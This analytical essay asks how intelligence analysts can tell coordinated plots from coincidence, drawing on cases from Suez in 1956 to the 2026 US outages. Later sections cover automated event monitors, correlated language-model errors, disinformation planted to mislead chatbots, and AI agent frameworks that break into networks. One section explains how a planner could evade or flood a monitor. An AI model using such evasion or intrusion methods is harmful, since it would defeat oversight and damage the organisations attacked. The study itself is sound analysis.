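From 22 to 24 October 1956, British, French and Israeli representatives met secretly at Sèvres, near Paris. They agreed that Israel would attack Egypt, and that Britain and France would then order both sides away from the Suez Canal and invade on the pretext of separating them. *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956* (Shlaim, 1997) reconstructs the meeting from British, French and Israeli sources, and says the main aim was to overthrow Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, destroyed his government's copy of the agreement and told Parliament that he had "no foreknowledge"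 of the Israeli attack, according to The Irish Times' *Revisiting the lessons of the Suez crisis nearly six decades on*, but an Israeli copy of the agreement survived.

The Suez attack surprised President Eisenhower, especially Israel's part in it, according to *The Musketeer’s Cloak*, an article on deception in the operation. American officials had seen Israel mobilise, but many thought Jordan was the likelier target. They had noticed the relevant incidents but missed the plot because they did not take seriously the possibility that two of their closest allies were conspiring with Israel.

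The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the opposite mistake when he publicly accused the United States on 31 October of colluding with Britain and France, according to *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back* (Maloney, 2026), a study based on declassified records. There was a plot, but the United States was not part of it and soon pressed its allies to withdraw.

The Hungarian uprising had separate origins. Unrest in Poland and Hungary grew after Khrushchev denounced Stalin in February, and the mass demonstration in Budapest took place on 23 October, while the secret Sèvres talks were still under way. The two crises did affect each other, however, and Suez may have influenced the Soviet decision to send troops back into Budapest. According to notes of the Soviet leaders' meeting on 31 October, Khrushchev argued that leaving Hungary would look weak so soon after the attack on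 Egypt. Maloney puts more weight on the killing of Hungarian secret policemen and the alarm of neighbouring communist leaders.

In September 1956, American analysts confused the Suez and Polish crises. The Soviet Union had cancelled leave for its entire armed forces, and the CIA took this as a signal to Britain and France. It seems not to have considered that Moscow might be preparing for trouble in Poland.

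### The four reports of 5 November

A popular story about the dangers of coincidence comes from the same crisis. On 5 November, Moscow sent Britain and France letters hinting at rocket attacks. Bracken, a political scientist, writes in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* that the American military headquarters in Europe received four alarming reports that night, all with innocent causes. He adds that General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to Eisenhower, reportedly feared the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which called for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

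| Report | Innocent cause, according to Bracken | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified jets over Turkey | A flock of swans on radar | British defences on Cyprus detected a large unidentified jet during the crisis |
| A hundred Soviet MiG-15 fighters over Syria | A much smaller escort for Syria's president, on his way home from Moscow | Time magazine reported that Soviet fighters escorted him on the way out |
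| A British Canberra aircraft shot down over Syria | Mechanical failure | Syria did shoot one down |
| A Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles | A long-scheduled exercise | The CIA's director warned the White House that Moscow was ready for a show of naval force |

The report that a Canberra had been shot down was true, but it was a mistake to see Soviet involvement. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1956) for 7 November reports a Damascus radio announcement that two Syrian aircraft had shot down one of three Canberras that had entered Syrian airspace. ACIG, an aviation history website, says that Syrian pilots did it in Meteors, British-built jets, which disproves Bracken's statement that only Soviet MiGs could have reached a Canberra. British sources at the time credited Soviet or Czech instructors flying MiGs, partly because they assumed that no Arab pilot could have managed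 it.

The date does not fit either. The Canberra was lost on 6 November on a flight to photograph Syrian airfields, so it is hard to see how the news could have reached a headquarters in Europe the night before. Perhaps an earlier, false report was circulating, or a later writer placed reports from two days on the same night.

The escort for the president's party is more plausible. Time's *The Middle East*, written during the crisis, mentions Soviet fighters escorting the party to the Crimea, though not on the way back. The CIA bulletin says that about twenty MiG-15s had apparently moved from Egypt to Syria before 1 November, and ACIG says that most of Syria's own MiGs were still in crates. It is therefore very unlikely that a hundred Soviet fighters were over Syria. The claims about the swans and the scheduled exercise rest on Bracken's account.

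The four-part story goes back at least to Bracken's 1983 book *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, published 27 years after the event, from which he adapted the article. Bracken writes that the White House's reaction "is not fully known", but later versions have dropped his caution. Phillips, in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, says the reports went to NORAD, the North American air defence command, which did not exist until 1957. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *A series of misinterpretations* says that NORAD "almost triggered nuclear strikes", whereas Bracken describes one general's reported worry.

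Records from the night itself show less panic. The Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Meeting Held in IAC Conference Room, Administration Building* (1956) show that the heads of American intelligence met from 9.30 pm until 1 am to consider the Soviet letters and "various types of evidence from numerous sources". The minutes do not name the four reports. Eisenhower wanted special watchfulness but had not declared a formal alert. According to Maloney, the military chiefs then proposed 13 measures, and Eisenhower approved all except moving the bombers' refuelling aircraft to forward bases. The chiefs told commanders in a message on 6 November that this was not a general alert.

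The crisis and the confusion are well documented, but one of the four innocent explanations is false, and the claim of a near-launch is weak. The general point still holds, because people were listing events before checking that they had happened. Eden himself told Eisenhower that two "unmistakably Russian" planes had attacked British air facilities. Bracken is probably right that the reports looked connected because they arrived together.

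The Soviet threat was also real. Maloney says that a Soviet bomber division in Ukraine was already on alert with nuclear weapons, unknown to American intelligence. On 19 and 20 November more than 20 Soviet bombers flew far into the Arctic, which he considers a deliberate signal. Analysts who had concluded from the swans that Soviet air activity was harmless would have been wrong two weeks later.

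### The Pueblo and the Tet offensive, 1968

On 23 January 1968 North Korea seized the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, off its east coast. North Korean forces killed one crew member and held the other 82 for eleven months. A week after the seizure, during Tet, the Vietnamese new year holiday, communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities in South Vietnam.

President Lyndon Johnson and several advisers suspected that North Korea wanted to draw American forces away from Vietnam and make South Korea bring home the troops it had sent there. Johnson still held this view in his memoir, *The Vantage Point* (1971). The suspicion was reasonable, because the seizure had the effect such a plan would have aimed for. Johnson responded by calling up more than 14,000 reservists and sending aircraft and warships towards Korea.

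Archives opened after the Cold War do not support the idea of a joint plan. In *The Soviet Union and the North Korean Seizure of the USS Pueblo* (2005), Sergey Radchenko used Russian records to show that North Korea had not told Moscow about the seizure in advance. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained about this lack of warning to the party's Central Committee in April 1968. Moscow also worried that Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, might pull it into a war through their alliance. In *A Dangerous Miscalculation* (2004), Mitchell Lerner used records from several communist states to argue that Kim acted mainly for reasons of his own, including his need to show strength at home.

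Hanoi had been planning its offensive since 1967, and the Pueblo left Japan on its first mission on 11 January 1968, so Hanoi cannot have chosen the date of Tet to coincide with the ship's capture. North Korea could still have known an offensive was coming and seized the ship to help. The Russian files make Soviet direction very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about a private understanding between Pyongyang and Hanoi, whose own archives are mostly closed.

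Analysts in Washington could have compared the seizure of the USS Pueblo in January 1968 with the base rate of North Korean attacks. Clashes and infiltrations along the border between the two Koreas had increased about tenfold from 1966 to 1967, and two days before the seizure North Korean commandos had tried to kill South Korea's president in Seoul. A North Korean attack was unremarkable in any given week of that winter, so its overlap with a major event in Vietnam needed much less explanation than it seemed to.

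Suspicion of Moscow returned in the 1980s, this time because of John Walker, an American naval officer who had begun selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in late 1967. The Pueblo carried the machines that used those keys. This gave Moscow a motive to have the ship seized, and it gained a great deal from the capture, but Soviet records suggest that it took advantage of the seizure without having planned it.

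### Mecca and Islamabad, 1979

On 20 November 1979 several hundred armen men seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca. Saudi Arabia cut its international telephone links, so people abroad guessed who was responsible. Iranian students had taken American diplomats hostage in Tehran sixteen days earlier, and The New York Times reported that the gunmen were believed to be militants from Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, suggested on the radio that the United States and Israel were behind the seizure.

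Both were wrong. The leader was Juhayman al-Otaybi, a Saudi preacher and former soldier in the National Guard, who considered the royal family corrupt and wanted to present one of his followers as the Mahdi, a redeemer expected before the end of the world. *Rejectionist Islamism in Saudi Arabia* (Hegghammer and Lacroix, 2007) reconstructs the group's history from its writings and from interviews with people who had known it. Of the 63 captured men whom the Saudi government executed, 41 were Saudis, and none was Iranian, American or Israeli.

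The group seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca on 20 November 1979 because it was the first day of the year 1400 in the Islamic calendar, and they expected the Mahdi at the turn of a century. The timing had nothing to do with Tehran. Anyone who had looked up the date in that calendar would have had an explanation for it before knowing who the men were.

Within hours of the accusation, on 21 November, a crowd in Islamabad who believed that Americans had attacked the mosque burned down the US embassy and killed four people who worked there, two Americans and two Pakistanis. Many of the protesters arrived in buses, so local groups had evidently done some organising, but those groups did not need instructions from Khomeini or from Mecca. Another crowd burned the US embassy in Libya on 2 December.

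The events in Tehran, Mecca, Islamabad and Tripoli were linked in different ways, though an analyst who listed them together might have seen a campaign against the United States. The Iranian revolution encouraged some protesters, the rumour about Mecca provoked others, and the men in the mosque there were fighting the Saudi monarchy. Officials and newspapers had inferred who was responsible from motive alone. A false attribution also caused one of the incidents, which made the cluster look bigger.

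### The Terror Network, 1981

In January 1981 Alexander Haig, the new American secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of training, funding and equipping international terrorists. Soon afterwards Claire Sterling, an American journalist living in Italy, published *The Terror Network*. It argued that groups as different as the Italian Red Brigades, the IRA and Palestinian factions drew on a shared network of training and arms that led back to Moscow. Sterling did not claim that the Soviet Union ordered each attack, but many readers took the book as proof of Soviet direction.

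CIA analysts drafted an assessment that found little evidence of such direction. William Casey, the agency's director, was dissatisfied and told them to read Sterling. After months of argument and rival drafts, the official estimate of May 1981 concluded that Moscow supported revolutionary violence, but that the evidence that it controlled purely terrorist groups in Western Europe was much weaker.

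Bob Woodward's *Veil* (1987), a book about Casey's CIA, reports that some of Sterling's evidence came from stories the agency itself had planted in the European press. Melvin Goodman, who worked on the Soviet Union at the CIA, later said the same. If so, Casey was using the agency's own propaganda as evidence against its analysts. This is a severe case of double counting, because the original source was not reporting a fact. It is unclear how much of Sterling's book this affected. Sterling also relied on trials, police and interviews, and the claim that stories were planted comes from insiders, some of whom had lost an argument with Casey.

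Later evidence partly vindicated her. In 1990 police found ten former members of the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group, living in East Germany under false names supplied by the Stasi, the secret police. The Stasi had also trained members of the group to use weapons. Soviet documents show that the KGB supplied arms to Wadie Haddad, who organised aircraft hijackings for a Palestinian faction. This evidence does not show that Moscow ran the groups as a network.

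The 1981 dispute went wrong partly because "support" could mean anything from sheltering a fugitive to choosing a target. An agency that asks separately who trained a group, who paid it and who chose its targets will get three answers. In this case, only some of them pointed to Moscow or its allies.

### The "Havana syndrome" reports

From late 2016, American diplomats and intelligence officers in Cuba reported hearing strange sounds or feeling pressure in the head, followed by dizziness, headaches and trouble concentrating. Similar reports then came from China, Europe and elsewhere, and officials suspected that a foreign power was using a weapon. In 2019 the biologists Alexander Stubbs and Fernando Montealegre-Z matched a recording of the sound, which had been part of the early evidence, to the call of a Caribbean cricket.

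The number of cases depended on how officials defined them. A 2018 study in the medical journal *JAMA* examined 21 people from the Havana embassy and reported cognitive problems. Two neuropsychologists, Sergio Della Sala and Roberto Cubelli, objected that the paper had described anybody below the 40th percentile on a test as impaired. By that rule, 40% of healthy people fail each test, and a healthy person who took ten unrelated tests would have only a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of passing them all.

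The government later adopted the broader term "anomalous health incidents" and urged its staff worldwide to report symptoms early. That was a sensible way to get people treated, but it produced around 1,500 reports, many of which turned out to have ordinary medical or environmental causes. In 2022 an expert panel working for the intelligence agencies used a stricter definition for a small group of cases. The definition required a sudden onset of sound or pressure, often on one side of the head; nearly simultaneous symptoms such as vertigo; a strong sense that the effect came from a particular place or direction; and no known medical or environmental cause. The panel thought pulsed electromagnetic energy could plausibly explain these cases.

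In March 2023 most US intelligence agencies judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible for Havana syndrome. A year later researchers at the US National Institutes of Health compared more than 80 patients with people in similar jobs and found no significant differences in their brain scans. The patients did report more fatigue and depression, and they had worse balance. Many had been scanned months after the event, so the scans would not have shown an injury that healed quickly.

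In a January 2025 update, five of the seven American intelligence agencies assessing Havana syndrome still thought foreign involvement very unlikely. One now saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new weapon against a small number of people. Another saw the same chance that somebody had developed such a weapon, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it. In January 2026 CNN reported that American officials had bought, through an undercover operation, a device that emitted pulsed radio waves and contained Russian parts. A working device would remove one objection to the weapon theory, that nobody had a small enough weapon, but it would not show that anybody had aimed it at a diplomat.

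These findings are compatible, because 1,500 reports can include many migraines and a few attacks. If a dozen people were attacked, the wide definition made them much harder to find, and a study that compares all the patients with healthy colleagues could miss them.

### The parcels of July 2024

Between 20 and 22 July 2024, parcels caught fire at a DHL freight centre at Leipzig airport, a courier depot near Warsaw and a DHL warehouse in Birmingham. Each fire was small, and warehouse fires are common. For weeks the public did not know that the fires were connected.

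Investigators found that all three parcels had been sent from Vilnius on 19 July, with incendiary material hidden in massage cushions and cosmetics tubes. A fourth parcel failed to ignite, which gave investigators an intact device. German authorities warned freight companies in August, and British police confirmed their investigation in October. The head of Germany's domestic intelligence service said only luck had kept the Leipzig parcel from catching fire in flight. In September 2025 Lithuanian prosecutors said they had identified 15 suspects and linked the organisers to Russian military intelligence.

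The courier's records linked the fires in Germany, Poland and Britain by showing that the parcels had been posted from the same city on the same date. Someone had to examine each case to find these details, which a list of fires would not include. A count of warehouse fires would not have revealed the plan, because three more would hardly change the total for a week in July. The Knox test, which looks for incidents close in both place and time, would also have missed it because the fires were too far apart. The delay before the public warning may have been due more to police secrecy than to ignorance, and it is still unclear from the published records exactly when each country realised that its fire was not an accident.

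### Jervis and Wohlstetter

Robert Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), and at greater length in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), that governments see other states as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are. One reason is that governments seldom see each other's blunders and quarrels. Another is that they learn about a foreign government's policy mostly from its foreign ministry, so they may mistake the ministry's position for that of the whole government and treat anything that contradicts it as deceit.

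Jervis's evidence came from examples in diplomatic history, so it shows that observers overestimate central control but not how often. Washington made this mistake when North Korea seized the USS Pueblo, overestimating Moscow's control over North Korea. The suggestion that one part of the Russian state might damage Baltic cables without another's knowledge is the kind of possibility Jervis thought observers neglect.

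Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) uses the records of the American inquiries into Japan's attack of December 1941 to explain why the United States was surprised. She called a clue to a particular danger a *signal*, and the mass of irrelevant or contradictory information around it *noise*. In September 1941 American codebreakers intercepted a message from Tokyo asking its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. After the attack, this looked like preparation for a bombing raid. But at the time Tokyo was also asking about ships in Manila, Panama and Seattle, and other evidence suggested an attack on the Soviet Union or South-East Asia.

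A reader of Jervis would be slow to connect separate events, while a reader of Wohlstetter would fear missing a connection. The risks of seeing a false pattern and of missing a real plan both depend on how much evidence an agency demands. In an invented example, 5 of every 100 clusters of events have a common planner. An agency that raises the alarm easily detects 80% of the plans but also sees a plan in 20% of the other clusters, so it finds four plans, misses one and raises 19 false alarms. If it demands more evidence, it might detect 40% of the plans and see a plan in only 3% of the other clusters. It would then find two plans, miss three and raise about three false alarms. Changing the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the agency needs evidence that better distinguishes a plan from coincidence, such as the parcels' postal records.

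Historical cases cannot show whether analysts more often see false patterns or miss real plans. Historians study Pearl Harbor and Suez because the attacks surprised governments, but they rarely write about an analyst who correctly judged two border clashes to be unrelated.

### Experiments on seeing false patterns

People readily see intention where there is none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, bullied or protected each other. The experiment is good evidence that movement can suggest a story, but the film-makers had designed the movements, and the students probably knew that the shapes had no intentions.

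In *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (2008), Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky tested whether feeling helpless makes people more likely to see patterns that aren't there. In one experiment, they gave some participants random feedback on a task, so that nothing they did helped, and then showed everyone grainy pictures. Those who had lacked control saw more objects in pictures that contained none. In other experiments, participants who lacked control also saw more conspiracies in stories. The result seemed to explain why officials find plots during a crisis.

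The idea that losing control makes people see false patterns has not held up well. Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder (2018) ran a series of experiments with methods similar to those of earlier studies and reported the result in their title, *Experimental Manipulations of Personal Control Do Not Increase Illusory Pattern Perception*. A later meta-analysis by Ana Stojanov and Jamin Halberstadt found little support for the idea that losing control makes people believe in conspiracies. Officials under pressure may still see false patterns, but the experiments on loss of control no longer give good reason to think the pressure is the cause.

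Evidence on whether some people are generally prone to seeing false patterns is also mixed. Sebastian Dieguez, Pascal Wagner-Egger and Nicolas Gauvrit (2015) asked people whether strings of letters looked random, and found that those who thought the strings weren't random were no more likely to believe in conspiracies. Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues (2018) did find a link, using coin tosses and abstract paintings. The different tasks may explain the conflicting results.

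A belief in conspiracy can also be a sensible inference. Clark McCauley and Susan Jacques (1979) found that students thought a conspiracy more likely when an attempt to kill a president succeeded than when it failed. The students also thought that conspirators succeed more often than lone gunmen. If that is true, the likelihood ratio for a successful attempt favours conspiracy, so the students used the evidence correctly, even though their judgment looks like a bias towards big causes for big events.

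Researchers can also be too quick to call a pattern false. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky analysed basketball shots and concluded that the "hot hand", a player's tendency to keep scoring after scoring several times, was an illusion. For three decades textbooks used the hot hand as a standard example of people misreading chance. Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo (2018) then found that the three researchers had wrongly expected a player without a hot hand to score at the same rate after a streak as after a run of misses.

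Three tosses of a fair coin show why that expectation is wrong. In six of the eight possible sequences, at least one toss follows a head. The share of those tosses that are also heads is 1 for HHH, ½ for HHT, 0 for HTH, 0 for HTT, 1 for THH and 0 for THT. These shares average 5/12, or about 42%, even though every toss has a 50% chance of being a head. A player who scored at the same rate after a streak as at other times was therefore doing better than chance would predict. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the figures from the 1985 shooting experiment for this bias, the data showed a clear hot hand.

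## Automated monitoring and AI as a cause of incidents

Software can check far more places each day than analysts can, so governments, researchers and newsrooms use it to look for clusters of incidents. Like people, it flags false patterns and misses real plans, and it can do so hundreds of times a year. Artificial intelligence also causes some of the incidents that the software counts.

### From a news story to an alert

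An automated monitor typically works in six steps:

1. Collect news articles, or readings from instruments such as satellites and ships' transponders.
2. Turn each article into an *event record*, which states who did what to whom, where and when.
3. Merge records that seem to describe the same event.
4. Count the records for each place and day, and compare the count with a baseline, such as the average for the past year.
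5. Convert the difference into an *anomaly score*, which is higher when the count would be rarer on an ordinary day.
6. Send an alert if the score passes a threshold.

If a region averages two records a day, the chance of nine or more arriving in one day is about one in 4,200 under the Poisson formula. Real news counts reach such levels much more often because one event can produce many articles.

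The best-known public system is GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, which processes news in more than 100 languages every 15 minutes. Wei Wang, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues tested its protest records in *Growing Pains for Global Monitoring of Societal Events* (2016). Among the records whose source article they could still open, only 21% described a real protest. The figure was about 80% for ICEWS, a US government-funded system. Software has since become much better at extracting events from text, but the errors still affect any analysis that uses records from those years as a baseline.

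ACLED employs people to read the reports and write the records. This is slower than automated coding, but it removes many duplicates and misreadings. Some errors remain. The political scientist Kristine Eck found uneven quality control and imprecise locations in ACLED's early records (*In Data We Trust?*, 2012).

Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run VIEWS, a system that forecasts how many people will die in armed conflict in each country up to three years ahead. In 2020 its organisers asked 15 teams to forecast changes in violence in Africa over the following months, and found that a combination of the teams' models beat the average single model. High accuracy in such forecasts can be misleading, as the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh explain in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022). Most violence happens where there was violence recently, so a model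 can score well by predicting more of the same and still fail to foresee a war in a country that has long been peaceful. VIEWS doesn't try to detect coordination, but its forecasts could supply a base rate for how many crises to expect at once if nobody is arranging them.

Al Jazeera's *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (2026) proposes a more ambitious monitor for news organisations. It would use language models to measure fear, anger and other emotions in the news, and self-exciting models such as Hawkes processes to assess whether events in a crisis are triggering further events. The proposal gives no accuracy figures. As evidence that the idea is feasible, it cites a report that Chinese actors were using AI to anticipate American operations in Iran from satellite images, ship signals and social media. A proper test would also count the operations that such a system predicted but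 that never happened.

### How one story becomes a pattern

In 2014 the website FiveThirtyEight used GDELT to chart kidnappings in Nigeria after Boko Haram, a militant group, abducted schoolgirls from Chibok. GDELT had counted news reports, so part of the apparent rise came from increased coverage, and the site published a correction.

Duplicated and misdated records can make one clash look like simultaneous crises in two regions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a news agency reports a border clash in region A and forty newspapers use the story. The software removes exact copies but keeps twelve rewritten versions as separate records. Six of those also mention a clash in region B last year, which the software dates to the day of publication. Each region normally produces one record a day, so both look highly unusual, although only one clash took place that day.

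A shared source can also make two regions appear connected all year round. Suppose each region's daily count is the sum of local reports, which vary independently, and reports from one international agency, which rise and fall in both regions with the number of editors on duty. If each part has a variance of 4, the correlation between the regions is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, even if the events are unconnected. Sources that copy each other are also synchronised, which complicates the Al Jazeera proposal's use of growing synchronisation between news sources as a warning sign.

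Analysts sometimes divide each region's count by that day's total number of articles. This removes the effect of a busy news day, but a huge story in one region then makes every other region look quiet. Keeping one record per original source is safer.

Instrument readings can also share a source, even though they don't depend on newspapers. In March 2024 internet traffic collapsed in about a dozen African countries on the same day because several undersea cables had broken near Ivory Coast, probably due to movement on the seabed. A monitor that treated each country's outage as a separate incident would have found a striking cluster of incidents in Africa.

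### An alarm for 12 regions

Suppose a monitor checks every pair of the 12 invented regions each day for unusual activity in both. There are 12 × 11/2 = 66 pairs, so the monitor runs 66 × 365 = 24,090 tests a year. Suppose also that two real campaigns take place during the year.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate per test | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of detecting a campaign | 90% | 50% |
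| False alerts a year | 241 | 2.4 |
| Campaigns detected | 1.8 | 1 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 0.7% | 29% |

If a monitor detects 90% of campaigns with a 1% false-alarm rate, more than 99 of every 100 alerts would still be wrong because real campaigns are so rare. A threshold strict enough to make nearly one alert in three correct would cause the monitor to miss half the campaigns.

The tests also overlap, because each region belongs to 11 pairs. This doesn't change the average number of false alerts, but it makes them arrive in bunches. A fault in one region's news feed can trigger alerts for up to 11 pairs on the same morning, which might look like a campaign centred on that region. Scanning all the regions together over time would require fewer tests, but it would give less information about which regions were involved.

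### Who reviews the alerts

Reviewing the 241 false alerts at two hours each would take one analyst about twelve weeks. If the analyst correctly dismisses 95% of them and keeps 90% of the real campaigns, 12 false alerts and 1.6 real ones are left, so about 12% of the remaining alerts are real. That is a large improvement, but it depends on the analyst staying careful after two hundred false alerts in a row.

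Language models are obvious candidates for the first review because boredom doesn't affect them. Published tests cover only parts of the job, since the right answers to real intelligence questions are often secret or unknown.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests how well people and models estimate the probabilities of future events. Scores are average squared errors, so lower is better. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It projected that models would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026. Good forecasting would help an analyst set priors, but it doesn't show that a model can distinguish coordinated crises from coincidental ones.

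Language models can infer causal links that the evidence does not support. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 invented medical scenarios in which the information did not support the conclusion that a treatment worked. Every model still tended to rate the treatments as effective. A crisis analyst would make the same kind of mistake by concluding that cable breaks cause border clashes when clashes are just as common in weeks without a break. An earlier test, *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin and colleagues, 2024), found that 17 models performed close to the level of guessing. Models have improved greatly since both tests, so the results do not show how often current models fail, but they are a reason to test current models on null cases, where the evidence shows no link.

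Taking the majority answer from several models helps less than it seems to, because models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong options, independent models would do so only a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

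Suppose, with invented numbers, that three models each mistake 10% of coincidences for coordinated plans. If their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong about the same coincidence only 0.1% of the time. If half of each model's mistakes came from a habit that all three learned from similar training texts, they would all be wrong about 5% of the time, and their agreement would be little stronger evidence of coordination than one model's judgment. An agency can measure how often its models make the same mistakes by testing them on past clusters of crises whose causes it already knows.

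### Feeding and evading a monitor

A planner who understands how the monitoring software works can evade it. Software that searches for incidents on the same day in two regions will miss incidents two weeks apart, and software that relies on news reports will miss incidents in places with few reporters.

A planner can also cause false alerts, for example by publishing invented incidents on dozens of websites. The operators may tire of the alerts and raise the threshold. In the example above, the stricter setting cuts the chance of detecting a real campaign from 90% to 50%. If the monitor uses prediction market prices, as in the Al Jazeera proposal, the planner could move a thinly traded price with a modest bet.

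Researchers disagree about how well planted news works on AI systems. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* and found disinformation in only 5% of answers. They concluded that the chatbots cited the network mostly when reputable sites had nothing on the subject. NewsGuard had based its questions on the network's own claims, which may explain much of the difference. The finding is still worrying for crisis monitoring, because reputable sites may have published very little in the first hours of a crisis in a remote place.

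### Accounts that act together

Coordination is easier to detect among social media accounts than among crises, since accounts leave thousands of dated actions. Diogo Pacheco and colleagues describe the usual method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2021):

1. Choose a behaviour that independent people would rarely share, such as posting the same images or the same hashtags in the same order.
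2. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is in that behaviour.
3. Keep only the links between the most similar pairs.
4. Examine the groups of accounts that remain connected.

Court records provide a rare check on this kind of evidence. South Korea's intelligence service secretly ran about a thousand Twitter accounts before the 2012 presidential election. Franziska Keller and colleagues studied the accounts identified in a trial and found that many had posted the same text at nearly the same moment, mostly during office hours.

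False positives come from people who coordinate openly or share an enthusiasm, such as activists copying a suggested message or fans promoting a singer. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Luis Vargas, Patrick Emami and Patrick Traynor (2020) trained software on the daily networks of known campaigns and legitimate communities. The software's F1 score, which combines the share of campaign activity found with the share of flags that are right, was 0.98 on later activity by campaigns it had been trained on. On unfamiliar campaigns, which are what an analyst faces in a new crisis, the score was 0.71, mainly because the software flagged more innocent activity.

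Automated monitoring can correctly detect a coordinated campaign without showing whether its operators caused the incident. If a thousand fake accounts start spreading rumours an hour after a power failure, somebody is exploiting the failure, but that person may have learned of it from the news. Posts that describe the failure before it happened would be much better evidence of a plan.

### Attack tools that many people share

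On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers use *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs that let a language model search a network for weaknesses and break in with little human help. The agency named six frameworks and said Artex was attracting the most attention. It said the weaknesses were all old and the tools were noisy enough to detect easily, at least for now.

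Some of the rise could be a reporting effect. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were finding and fixing flaws at an extraordinary rate, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks on those flaws. Three weeks later the agency described a rise that had begun in September. Attacks may have surged in November, or victims' reports may have taken weeks to arrive.

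Artex shows how one tool can produce many incidents without a common planner. A developer released it as free software on GitHub in the summer of 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and states use it, and that some break-ins went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies and a commercial version were still spreading. The FBI's alert of 13 November, which Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints, links Artex to the theft of about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions. It also links the tool to a breach affecting customers of a cloud backup service, which led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 other organisations.

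An analyst who found Artex in both cases would have learned almost nothing about whether one group was responsible. In an earlier invented example, a shared technical trace raised the probability of a common planner from 17% to 89%, because unconnected attackers would leave it only 1% of the time. If the trace showed only that the attackers used Artex, and 30% of unconnected attackers used it, the probability would rise only to about 22%. Unconnected attacks may also resemble each other in timing and choice of target, since programs that use the same model are likely to try the same weaknesses first.

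Server addresses are better evidence, and *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI's December notice lists 102 of them. Counting the servers that run Artex doesn't show how many attackers there are, though. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 exposed control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the developer withdrew the program, but notes that some belong to researchers and professional testers.

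### The American outages of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, a Microsoft failure stopped more than 450 million people from sending or receiving email. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for over four hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,000 flights. The FBI published its Artex alert the same day. Customers of several large banks reported outages on 16 November, and the National Security Agency's internal network failed on 17 November.

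Stanton (2026) pointed out in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence tied any of the outages to the tool. On 18 November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the disruptions were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, "based on what we know today" (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*). That qualification was appropriate because only six days had passed since the first outage, and investigators had needed months to connect the SolarWinds intrusions to a Russian service.

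*DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026) quotes Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, offering AI as an explanation. Mullin relayed an expert's idea that AI programs rewrite code so fast that one fix sets off other changes, as in a house renovation. AI would then be a common cause of the outages without anyone intending harm, but Mullin gave no evidence that this had happened in any of them.

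*What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) describes a more ordinary way AI could cause outages. AI tools are finding flaws in critical software, companies are hurrying to install the repairs, and hurried repairs can break things. If repairs caused the outages, each outage should have followed an installation, and organisations that postponed their updates should have had fewer failures. The National Security Agency's outage fits this explanation because it came during scheduled maintenance. The aviation failure fits less well, since Edwards attributes it to instability in old equipment.

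One real attack happened in the same days. Stanton reports that on Monday hackers exploited a flaw in Optimizely, a service for improving websites, to insert malicious code into the sites of at least 178 organisations. This was a single attack despite the number of victims, and it doesn't make the email failure or the grounding any more suspicious.

### AI models that left their tests

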